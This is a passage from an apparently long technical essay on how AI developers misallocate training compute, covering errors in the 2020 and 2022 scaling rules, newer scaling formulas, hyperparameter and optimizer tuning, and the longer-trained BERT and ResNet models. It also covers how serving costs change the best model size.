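| Exponent | Times too large at Chinchilla's budget | Compute needed, relative to the best allocation |
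|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 30 | 31 times |
| 0.71 | 8 | 4.3 times |
| 0.60 | 2.9 | 1.5 times |
| 0.57 | 2.1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The rule that Kaplan and colleagues recommended gives a model about 6.6 times too large for Gopher's budget. That error falls between those from an exponent of 0.57, which would be fairly harmless, and an exponent of 0.84, which would be severe.

The mistakes went unnoticed in the data partly because two of them offset each other. The long warmup and large batches made small models' losses too high, by as much as 0.5 each, while the missing last layer made their compute look too low. When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss against compute, the curve from the faulty setup lay almost on top of the curve from the fully corrected one. Kaplan and colleagues had a smooth line that predicted the loss about as well as a correct experiment would have at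 those budgets, and only the model sizes along it were wrong.

A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence of a good allocation. Predicting a run outside the fitted range is a harder test. With tuned settings, Porian and colleagues could predict the loss of a 901-million-parameter model at about three times their largest fitted budget. The trends from the other versions of the experiment extrapolated poorly.

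### Checking the 2022 rule for the same faults

DeepMind's rule also rests on extrapolating from small runs to large budgets, so it could contain the same type of fault. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for one in the parameter counts by reanalyzing the 2022 runs, which used models from 44 million to 16 billion parameters. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under each of their three readings of the counts, although it fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. Even at the fastest rate of decline, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would lower the ratio by only about 6.

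The ratio drifted much more when they deliberately added a constant to every parameter count. As that constant rose from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted exponent α, which governs how fast the size penalty shrinks, rose from 0.20 to 0.48. If the data exponent stays at its refit value of 0.37, the best model size grows as C^0.65 when the constant is minus 40 million and as C^0.43 when it is plus 40 million. Forty million parameters is only 0.25% of a 16-billion-parameter model but nearly all of the smallest model. The last layer that Kaplan and colleagues left out likewise makes up a much larger share of small models than of large ones.

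Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's guidance. That seems right as far as counting goes, but reanalyzing old runs can't reveal a fault that all of them share, such as a poor choice of batch size for small models. Porian and colleagues' independent reproduction at 0.50 is more reassuring on this point, because they tuned those settings themselves.

DeepMind's second method also has a known weakness, because it fits a parabola to a loss curve that isn't really one at each compute budget. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) cites work by Czech and others from the same year, which found that this mismatch biases the estimate when the tested model sizes span a wide range or lie off to one side of the best size.

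### A formula in which size and data interact

Because the Chinchilla formula simply adds its two penalties, it implies that another billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested that assumption and found it false. In their data, larger models gained more from extra text. They proposed a formula with one more exponent:

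L = E + (a/N^α + b/D^β)^k.

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, size and data reinforce each other.

The Meta team fitted both formulas to two sets of runs. Farseer, a public set, has 404 runs with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, plus seven larger runs of up to 25 billion. The team's own set has 134 runs with models of up to 4.9 billion parameters, plus three larger runs of up to 10.8 billion. In both sets, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On the team's three largest runs, which they had kept out of the fit, the new formula cut the average error in predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Farseer's seven largest, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas did about equally well.

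The formulas can lead to very different allocations. Videau and colleagues describe a 100-fold gap between the optimal ratios of tokens to parameters at frontier scale, but their calculation for 2 × 10²⁵ operations gives a gap of just over tenfold. Fitted to the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter at that budget, and the new formula gives between 20 and 40. With the fitted exponents, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, so reaching 100-fold would take at least a million times more compute. The tenfold figure is itself an extrapolation to nearly 5,000 times the largest compute budget in the main Farseer grid.

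The 380 figure comes from refitting the additive formula to new data, and it is far from the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who ignored both formulas and used the rule of thumb would have ended up at the edge of the range that the new formula recommends. The risk is to a more careful developer who fitted the additive formula to a large set of runs and trusted the result.

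The best ratio under the new formula also doesn't change in a consistent direction as compute grows. It falls in the Farseer data, roughly as C^−0.11, but rises in the Meta team's own runs, roughly as C^0.07. The Meta team attributes such differences to the training data, model design and tuning of each set of runs, and warns that a badly tuned set could distort the best ratio, as happened in 2020.

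Researchers even disagree about the same runs. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) grouped the Farseer runs by compute, found the best model size in each group and concluded that it grows as C^0.50, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. Videau and colleagues, using two methods that don't assume any loss formula, found a falling ratio that corresponds to about C^0.57. Across the main Farseer grid's full range of compute, the two exponents give sizes that differ by a factor of only 1.7. By the penalty formula, an error that large wastes about a tenth of the compute and raises the reducible loss by about 2%, which makes it hard to detect.

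Liu and Gore have a theoretical reason to expect a constant ratio. They argue that generic features of current language models fix both exponents at one third, whatever the data. The evidence for this is suggestive, and they present it as a hypothesis. If it is right, the reducible loss is c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3), and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³.

The constants c_N and c_D depend on the data, the design and the training settings. The best ratio depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, so a 10% change in c_D/c_N moves it by about a third. On this view, an outdated constant is a bigger risk for developers than a wrong slope, because a ratio measured on one recipe may be wrong for the next. The resulting error would be the same at every budget, so extrapolation would not increase it.

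### What a hundredfold error would cost

Suppose a laboratory's ratio of tokens to parameters were wrong by a factor of 100. With a fixed compute budget, a model ten times too small trains on ten times too much text, so the model's size would be wrong by a factor of 10. Under the refit of the Chinchilla formula, a model that far from the best size needs about 5.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Videau and colleagues calculated a gap at 2 × 10²⁵ operations between 380 tokens per parameter and 20 to 40. That gap corresponds to an error in size of a factor of 3 to 4.4, which multiplies the compute needed by roughly 1.6 to 2.2.

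These costs depend on the loss formula. Near the best size, a model that is m times too large or too small needs about

exp(½(α + β) × (ln m)²)

times as much compute. The refit exponents add up to 0.71, which is where the 0.36 in the earlier version of this rule came from. The extra exponent k drops out, because it changes the loss from a bad allocation and the loss from a smaller budget in the same way. But adding k to the formula also changes the fitted values of α and β, sometimes by a lot.

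| Runs | Formula | α + β | Compute cost of a size ten times off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 DeepMind runs | Chinchilla, refit | 0.71 | 5.4 to 5.6 times |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.71 | 5 to 6 times |
| Meta's own | Chinchilla | 0.65 | about 5 times |
| Meta's own | Skaling | 1.36 | 13 to 17 times |

(The last column uses the full penalty formula, since the approximation above is too rough for errors this large.)

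On Meta's own runs, the new formula estimates a 17-fold gain from correcting the same mistake, roughly three times the refit's estimate of 5. The new formula predicted those runs much better, so I would give its estimate some weight. That estimate is still below the 26-fold gain that would count as a sudden jump, although not by much. A model would have to be 12 to 15 times off to reach that threshold under the new formula, compared with about 27 times under the refit. I would treat 5 as a reasonable guess that could be badly off, given the estimate of 17.

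### Whether the experiments could reveal a wrong ratio

A laboratory can only correct its ratio if its test runs contain the necessary information, and many published sets of runs barely do. Suppose that every run uses the same ratio r, so that D = rN, and that the two exponents are equal. The reducible loss becomes

a/N^α + b/(rN)^α = (a + b/r^α)/N^α.

The runs then determine only the sum in the brackets. Any split of that sum between a and b fits equally well, but the best allocation depends on the split. Real exponents aren't exactly equal, but they are close enough that the problem remains.

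*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test that researchers can apply before training anything. It checks whether the planned ratios of tokens to parameters vary enough to separate the size term from the data term. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed. DeepMind's 2022 design passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. One that used six ratios between 10 and 60 failed, as did one that used 20, 40, 100 and 200. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues take to mean that the split between size and data is poorly determined, but the fit is not useless.

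They also trained about 1,900 small models, from 5 to 77 million parameters, to test how much coverage matters. One design used only 12 ratios between 1 and 5, while the other crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text. The crossed design predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, and the crossed design implied C^0.68. Neither exponent is reliable (the second fit estimated an irreducible loss of zero, which is impossible for real text), but they differ by more than the exponents in the 2020 and 2022 rules do. The crossed design's advantage may not carry over to larger models. When the team compared subsets of published runs, some with more than a billion parameters, the subsets with better coverage predicted better only about half the time at the team's standard threshold.

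A developer who fits a scaling law only to runs with 20 tokens per parameter will get a neat line whether or not 20 is the best ratio, so a wrong ratio could last a long time.

Good coverage doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs, including the 2022 DeepMind runs with models of up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and extended all the fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from software that stopped before reaching the best fit. But in a synthetic example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of 75.

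This work concerns the predicted loss at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, so it doesn't show that the ratio is wrong. But a laboratory whose forecast is uncertain by a factor of 14 in compute can't tell from one disappointing run that a bad allocation wasted a factor of 2, or even 5. Forecasts over shorter distances should be tighter, and a direct comparison like Gopher against Chinchilla avoids the problem but requires a second large run.

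### The private rules of leading laboratories

Outsiders can't apply any of these tests to the rules that leading laboratories use now, because those rules are private. Videau and colleagues write that such laboratories mostly forecast large runs by scaling up at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The only developer they cite for this is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published its method in 2024, and even its results are disputed. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on one public dataset and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the data in its runs.

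For the other leading developers, the public doesn't know which loss formula they fit, how widely they vary the ratio of training data to model size in test runs, or whether they retune the optimizer at every size. Knowing a model's size and training data wouldn't show whether its developer's scaling law is right, since the developer may train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

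Any remaining error is probably modest, because the known faults are public and checking for them takes little compute. The 302 Farseer runs that Videau and colleagues used for fitting took about 5 × 10²² operations in total, or 0.25% of a single training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that spends heavily on training has a strong incentive to do such checks.

The same argument would have sounded convincing in 2021, though. Each of the fixed-schedule experiments by Porian and colleagues took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.03% of the compute used to train Gopher, yet several well-funded companies trained oversized models before DeepMind published its correction. Researchers missed the problem because their results fit a smooth line and they had no particular reason to suspect the warmup or the last layer, not because checking took too much compute. A fault that nobody has thought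 of yet would be as easy to miss, even if fixing it took equally little compute.

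## Learning rates, batch sizes and optimizer settings

Besides splitting compute between parameters and text, a developer has to pick hyperparameters, the settings that control how training changes the model. Poor choices for small models helped produce the faulty 2020 scaling rule. Poor choices at any size also waste compute directly and can make a new training method look much better than it is.

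At each training step, the software uses a batch of text to calculate the gradient g, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Plain SGD moves all the parameters θ a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η × g.

Here η is the learning rate. If it is very low, the run ends before the parameters have moved far. If it is very high, each step overshoots, and the loss may rise sharply and never recover.

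AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, makes three changes to SGD, which Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, sets out in full. It replaces the gradient with m, an average of recent gradients, so that random wobbles partly cancel. It divides by √v, where v is an average of recent squared gradients, so that parameters with tiny gradients still move. And it adds weight decay, λ, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and keeps any of them from growing very large:

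θ ← (1 − ηλ) × θ − η × m/√v.

(Real code adds a couple of small corrections.)

A gradient computed from a few sentences is a noisy estimate of what would help on text in general. Making the batch four times as large halves the noise, but the same training text then gives only a quarter as many steps. Large batches also let many chips share the work of each step, so developers often choose them for speed.

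### Why the best values change

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) use a toy network in *Tensor Programs V* to explain why the best learning rate depends on model size. The network has n hidden units, and its output is the sum v₁u₁x + v₂u₂x + … + vₙuₙx. The u's and v's start out random, with mixed signs, so the terms mostly cancel. One step of SGD adds the same multiple of each u to the matching v, so every term gains a part containing u². Because u² is never negative, these parts add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by an amount proportional to n. A learning rate that works for a narrow network is therefore far too large for a much wider one.

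In a test on small images, the best learning rate differed by about a factor of ten between networks 256 and 8,192 units wide. Lowering the rate for the whole model is a poor fix because only some layers need a lower rate, and others, such as the embedding, would then hardly learn.

Training length matters too. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, start from a mathematical upper limit on the error that remains after K steps with batch size b. For fixed momentum and long runs, it has roughly the form

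P/(ηK) + Q/√b + Rη,

where P, Q and R are constants. The first term is large when the parameters haven't moved far enough, the second comes from noise in the gradients, and the third from steps that are too long. The sum is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√K. A run on T tokens has T/b steps, so

best η ∝ √(b/T).

Substituting this into the sum leaves one term that grows as √(b/T) and one that falls as 1/√b, so the best batch size grows as √T. Under this theory, a developer who trains the same model on 100 times as much text should use batches ten times as large and about a third of the learning rate.

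The exponents are only a guide, because they come from minimizing an upper limit on the loss rather than the loss itself. In a small experiment by Shulgin and colleagues, the best learning rate rose with batch size, which is consistent with the exponents. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, and the best of the rates they tried was 0.001 with batches of 32 passages, 0.003 with 128 and 0.01 with 512.

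These problems would matter little if developers could try several values of each setting at full scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned eight AdamW settings in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Trying every combination of five values for each would take 390,625 training runs. Even five full runs to tune only the learning rate are usually a poor use of compute. If the best value improves results as much as doubling compute, the developer would gain more by putting the compute from all five runs into one larger run. Leaving a twofold waste in place can therefore be sensible, unless the developer can find the best value with less compute.

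### Copying settings from a small model

Yang and colleagues found a cheaper way, which they call µTransfer:

1. Rewrite the model so that each layer's initial values and learning rate depend on its width in a particular way. With Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers falls in proportion to 1/width, while that of the embedding stays the same.
2. Tune a much smaller version of the model, trying many combinations of settings.
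3. Copy the best settings to the full-size model without tuning it at all.

After the first step, each update changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so the best settings stay roughly the same as width changes.

On a translation task, the same compute could test 5 combinations of settings on the full model of 40 million parameters, or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. The team repeated each search 25 times and scored the results in BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The best scores were almost identical, 35.45 for tuning the full model directly and 35.53 for µTransfer, which copies settings from the narrower version. But the worst quarter of direct searches scored 33.62 or below, compared with 35.27 or below for µTransfer, so most of the benefit came from avoiding unlucky searches. Copying settings without first rewriting the model made training fail completely.

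The best-known test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team tuned a model 168 times smaller, which took 7% as much compute as the full run.

| | 6.7B, µTransfer | 6.7B, original settings, re-run | 13B, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
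| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, several examples given | 72.4% | 66.4% | 71.3% |

Yang and colleagues judged the retuned model comparable to the 13-billion-parameter one across all their tests, which suggests about a twofold gain. The estimate from the loss is similar, since lowering it by 0.05 at this scale takes about 2.6 times the compute under the refitted Chinchilla formula.

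However, the re-run mistakenly used a different method of representing word positions, and the retuned model used more precise arithmetic because its training kept diverging otherwise. Some of the gain may come from these differences, so 2.6 could easily be too high an estimate of the effect of the settings alone.

If the full-size GPT-3 had settings as poor as those of the 6.7-billion-parameter version, and if the gains multiply, correcting its size (a factor of 1.6) and its settings (up to 2.6) would have been equivalent to up to about four times its compute. This is a guess, because nobody has retuned the full-size model. Even so, the gain is far below the 26-fold gain that a sudden jump would need. Part of it would also count as a new method, because no single learning rate suits every layer of a standard wide model.

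µTransfer has limits. The theory covers width, while the evidence for other changes, such as longer training, is only experimental. Yang and colleagues also list weight decay among the settings that don't transfer. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, later found that, for models with 20 tokens per parameter, weight decay works best when it falls in proportion to 1/width.

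### Fitting laws for the best settings

Developers can also measure the best settings at several small scales and extrapolate, as they do for model size. Wen and colleagues searched for the best settings at 12 combinations of model size and training data, with models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. For each setting h whose best value changed with scale, they fitted a formula of the form

h = c × N^(−A) × D^(−B) + h₀.

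They then checked the formula for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

These searches are expensive. One set of runs, by Li and others in 2025, took nearly a million GPU-hours. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reduced the cost by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula into one term for batch size and another for the number of steps. The split formula can use runs with poor batch sizes, which a search for the single best value throws away. With only 28% of Li's runs, Schaipp found that the best batch size grows as D^0.555, close to the D^0.571 that Li and others had found with all of them. Fitting a line through the best batch sizes in the reduced set gave D^0.210, which is badly wrong. (Schaipp's fit also put the irreducible loss near zero, so the formula shouldn't decide model size.)

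Published laws for batch size still conflict. The table applies the four laws Schaipp lists to a small and a large amount of training data. The values for the *Power Lines* law assume passages of 2,048 tokens.

| Law | Growth with data | Best batch, 100 billion tokens | Best batch, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | D^0.688 | 3.2 million tokens | 76 million tokens |
| Li and others, 2025 | D^0.571 | 1.1 million | 15 million |
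| Schaipp, 2026 | D^0.566 | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| *Power Lines*, 2025 | D^0.383 | 1.0 million | 6 million |

The disagreement grows from threefold to thirteenfold for the same reason that the 2020 rule went wrong at large budgets. The disagreement may do less harm here because, in the theory of Shulgin and colleagues, many ways of increasing the batch size work almost equally well if the developer also adjusts the learning rate and momentum.

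Most developers also set warmup by habit, as a fixed number of steps or a fixed share of the run. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) tuned it jointly with the learning rate on models of 60 to 350 million parameters. The best runs spent between 23% and 39% of their steps on warmup. With short warmups, training at the best learning rates was worse or failed, so a search that used only short warmups would miss those rates. A 10% warmup raised loss by about 0.013 on average, equivalent to losing roughly 5% of compute under the refitted Chinchilla formula. However, most of these runs kept the learning rate constant after warmup, while many developers lower it.

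Any such law also depends on which loss the developer measures. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Russian technology company Yandex, says the team first chose settings by the loss on text held out from the training data. But ranking models by that loss gave quite a different order from ranking them by benchmark scores. The two rankings had an agreement score of 42%, compared with 87% to 94% when the loss was measured on hand-picked test sets. Switching to better test sets raised the predicted learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082.

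A bigger error can come from a change in which resource is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) considers a developer with plenty of compute but a fixed amount of text, who has to train on the same text repeatedly. The model then starts to memorize the text, which weight decay helps to prevent. The paper found that the best weight decay in this situation is 30 times the standard value. The standard value was reasonable for developers who used each text about once, but it becomes a misallocation as compute grows faster than the supply of text. Anyone can correct it by changing one number. The paper also achieved a further gain by combining several separately trained models, but that is a new method rather than a correction.

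### What happens when researchers retune the old method

In the 2010s researchers kept publishing new recurrent designs for language models, each apparently better than the last. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic search program to tune two of these designs and the standard LSTM. The LSTM beat both newer designs and set records on two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

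Regularization, meaning measures against memorizing the training text, mattered most. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019), which followed the same procedure, lists seven tuned settings for the LSTM, five of which control regularization. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) also set records with an LSTM, but it introduced new forms of regularization, so tuning can't explain all of its improvement.

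In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tested LARS, an optimizer designed for very large batches. LARS held the speed records for training a standard image classifier, and nobody had published a matching result with an ordinary optimizer. Nado and colleagues tuned Nesterov momentum, a decades-old variant of SGD, for the same task with batches of 32,768 images. Over 50 runs each, both optimizers had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target of 75.9% in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

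LARS beat Nesterov momentum by 75.97% to 75.79% with one shape of warmup, but lost by 75.69% to 75.92% with another. If the two optimizers had been compared only under identical settings, the choice of warmup would have decided the winner. The team also found that tuned Adam beat LAMB, a relative of LARS, at training the language model BERT with batches of 65,536. LAMB's designers had claimed that Adam couldn't scale beyond batches of 16,384.

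Wen and colleagues did the largest of these comparisons. Researchers had often claimed that their new optimizers for language models needed only half as much training as AdamW. Many of them had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, one setting at a time, until no change helped. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best, such as Muon, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Their advantage was largest in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times AdamW's speed at 1.2 billion parameters. A fitted curve predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

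Qiu and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of that study, argue that the decline itself results from poor tuning. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon and two similar optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by the rules that suit AdamW, its speed fell below 1.1 times AdamW's at the largest size.

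This objection has some merit. Wen and colleagues ran their full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so they extrapolated Muon's settings at that size. But the advantage of the matrix-based optimizers had already fallen to a factor of about 1.3 at 0.5 billion parameters, where every optimizer got its own search. The two teams also used different batch sizes. Neither tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so the gain for a modern large model could be a factor of 1.4, a factor of 1.1 or nothing. Yandex and the makers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, both chose Muon, which suggests they expected some benefit.

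### How poor baselines inflate new methods

If W is the factor by which poor settings increase the compute a method needs, then

measured gain = true gain × (W of the old method ÷ W of the new one).

If the old method's settings waste half its compute, a new method that is no better but has good settings will appear to double effective compute. If an optimizer's designers measured a gain of 2x and its true gain is 1.4x, the remaining factor of 1.43 came from tuning, which is a little over half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If the true gain is 1.1x, tuning accounts for 86%.

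Laboratories using AdamW may still have made real progress by switching to the new optimizer. One with poor AdamW settings would have gained the full factor of two and would reasonably have credited the idea behind the new optimizer, though it could have got most of that gain by changing its learning rate. A laboratory that had already tuned AdamW would have gained only a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

### Methods that make good settings easier to reach

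Comparing every method at its best can also undervalue methods that work well with roughly correct settings, which matters because developers get only one attempt at a large run. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, four of AdamW's settings needed retuning as models grew, but only one of Muon's, the learning rate, did. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's weight decay needs scaling as well. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon's best learning rate drifts with model width, but copying it from a small model still works almost perfectly because the loss changes so little around the best value.

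Part of Adam's advantage over SGD comes from training SGD with batches that are too large. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model with both optimizers, tuning the learning rate and momentum. SGD matched Adam with small batches but fell behind as batches grew. In a one-billion-parameter model trained with batches of about 16,000 tokens, SGD outperformed Adam.

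But small batches are too slow for a large run. Yandex trained its model on 17.5 trillion tokens in the main stage, in about 530,000 steps of 33 million tokens each. Batches of 16,000 tokens would have required about a billion steps, which would have taken more than three years even at ten steps a second. Adam lets a developer use thousands of chips at once, and no known setting of SGD does the same. Most of Adam's practical value therefore counts as a gain from a new method, even though a fair test at small batches shows no gain over SGD.

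Sometimes a better setting can't be used until another problem is fixed. When Yandex's team first used the learning rate that their law predicted, the loss spiked, which hadn't happened in their smaller models. The team reproduced the spike with less compute in a model with the full width but fewer layers, and traced it to runaway values inside parts of the network. Several known fixes failed or hurt performance, and another slowed training by 5%. Adding a small penalty for large values solved the problem with no visible downside. Before that fix, switching to the better learning rate would have ruined the run, so the old rate wasn't a misallocation.

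Yandex also measured the effect of the new settings by training four models on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time. New data raised the average benchmark score from 63.0% to 67.0%, new architecture raised it to 68.6%, and new hyperparameters raised it to 69.1%. The hyperparameters contributed about a twelfth of the total gain, and a few scores fell when the team introduced them. Their share might have differed if the team had made the changes in another order, and it would surely have been larger if the company had started with settings as poor as those in the GPT-3 recipe.

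## Training duration: from BERT to today's small models

A developer can also train a model for longer without changing its size or design. Other teams did this with BERT and ResNet-50, and both models improved a great deal, partly because of better settings and partly because of extra compute.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Google released BERT in 2018. It learns by filling in hidden words in a passage, and its larger version has about 335 million parameters. Within a year, *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) trained the same architecture with a new procedure and matched or beat every model that had been published since BERT.

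| Training run | Text | Passages read | Compute (10²⁰ operations) | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 1.9 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, same text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 6.4 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 6.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, 3 times longer | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 19 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, 5 times longer | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 32 | 89.4 | 90.2 |

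SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The compute figures come from *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a rival training method, except the 19, which is three times the 6.4 above it.

The first RoBERTa run used the same text as BERT and achieved 5.5 of the 7.6 points eventually gained on SQuAD 2.0. It also used 3.4 times the compute, so better settings can't explain all of that gain. Between the third row and the last, five times the compute added 1.7 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.9 on MNLI. If compute had helped at the same rate in the first run, it would explain 1.3 and 0.7 points of that run's gains. That leaves 4.2 and 1.7 points for better settings, or about half of the total gain on each test.

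Half is probably too high, because extra compute usually helps more early in training than late. The compute ratio may also be too low, because the figure in *ELECTRA* seems to count BERT's training passages at full length, although Google shortened them for the first 90% of training.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the settings more cleanly in experiments at equal compute on the smaller BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Google had also trained BERT to guess whether two passages came from the same place in a document. Dropping this exercise and packing the text differently raised the MNLI score from 84.0 to 84.7. Making the batches eight times larger, with an eighth as many steps and a retuned learning rate, raised it to 85.2. Together, these changes added about one point without extra compute, so they are corrections in the strict sense. Batches 32 times larger scored only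 84.6, but the team used that size for RoBERTa because it is easier to spread over many chips.

Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained", but it was not undertrained by the Chinchilla standard of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Counting repeats, BERT may have had as many as 390 tokens per parameter, and the longest RoBERTa run processed about 2.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 5,900 per parameter. DeepMind fitted its ratio to models that learn from every token, whereas BERT and RoBERTa predict only 15% of them, but counting just those still gives RoBERTa nearly 900 per parameter. A team free to choose the model's size could perhaps have used RoBERTa's compute better by training a larger model, but RoBERTa was a big improvement for anyone who wanted a model of that size.

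### ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 with 26 million parameters. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept its architecture, introduced three new training recipes and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The compute column below assumes that the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of pixels.

| Recipe | Passes through the images | Image width in training | Compute, relative to 2015 | Accuracy |
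|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 pixels | 1 | 75.3% |
| Later standard version | 90 | 224 | 1 | 76.1% |
| New, short | 100 | 160 | 0.6 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The short recipe beat the later standard version by 2.0 points with a little over half the compute, so more compute can't explain that gain. The long recipe added another 2.3 points with about 12 times the compute of the short one.

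Most of the better recipe doesn't count as a corrected misallocation, because it relies on techniques that researchers invented after 2015, such as Mixup, which blends two training images into one. Changing the settings in the original code could not have produced these techniques. But tuning also mattered. Within the medium recipe, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 increased accuracy from 78.2% to 79.9%.

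Training for longer without the new techniques could even lower accuracy. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) started with ResNet-200, a larger relative, which had an accuracy of 79.0%. A smoother learning rate schedule raised this to 79.3%, but increasing training from 90 to 350 passes through the data then lowered it to 78.8%, because the network began to memorize its training images. After the team added several methods to limit memorization, the longer run reached 82.2%. Two small changes to the architecture raised accuracy to 83.4%.

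The largest single step in that series, 1.5 points, came from lowering one number, the weight decay. In a ResNet-200 without the other regularization methods, the same change reduced accuracy by 0.8 points. So the old weight decay suited the old recipe and became a mistake only when the rest of the recipe changed.

### Adding the cost of serving

Both retrainings kept the model's size fixed. The Chinchilla calculation lets size vary, but it counts only the compute spent on training. A popular model goes on using compute every time somebody asks it a question. Each token it reads or writes takes about 2N operations, without the other 4N that training needs. If it serves S tokens over its lifetime, the total is

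C = 6ND + 2NS.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the N and D that reach a chosen loss with the smallest total. With the Chinchilla loss formula, the best choice satisfies

α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β × (1 + S/(3D)).

With no serving, S is zero and the condition is the same as before. As S grows, the weight on the right side increases, so the best model is smaller and trains for longer, with a larger penalty for its size and a smaller one for its data. The 3 appears because training on a token takes three times as much compute as serving one.

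Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues compare that model with one of 7 billion parameters that reaches the same loss:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
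| Serving compute | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train, which is waste by the Chinchilla standard. But it uses 12 billion fewer operations for every token it serves, so after about 590 billion tokens it has used less compute overall than the larger model. After 2 trillion tokens, it has used 17% less for training and serving combined.

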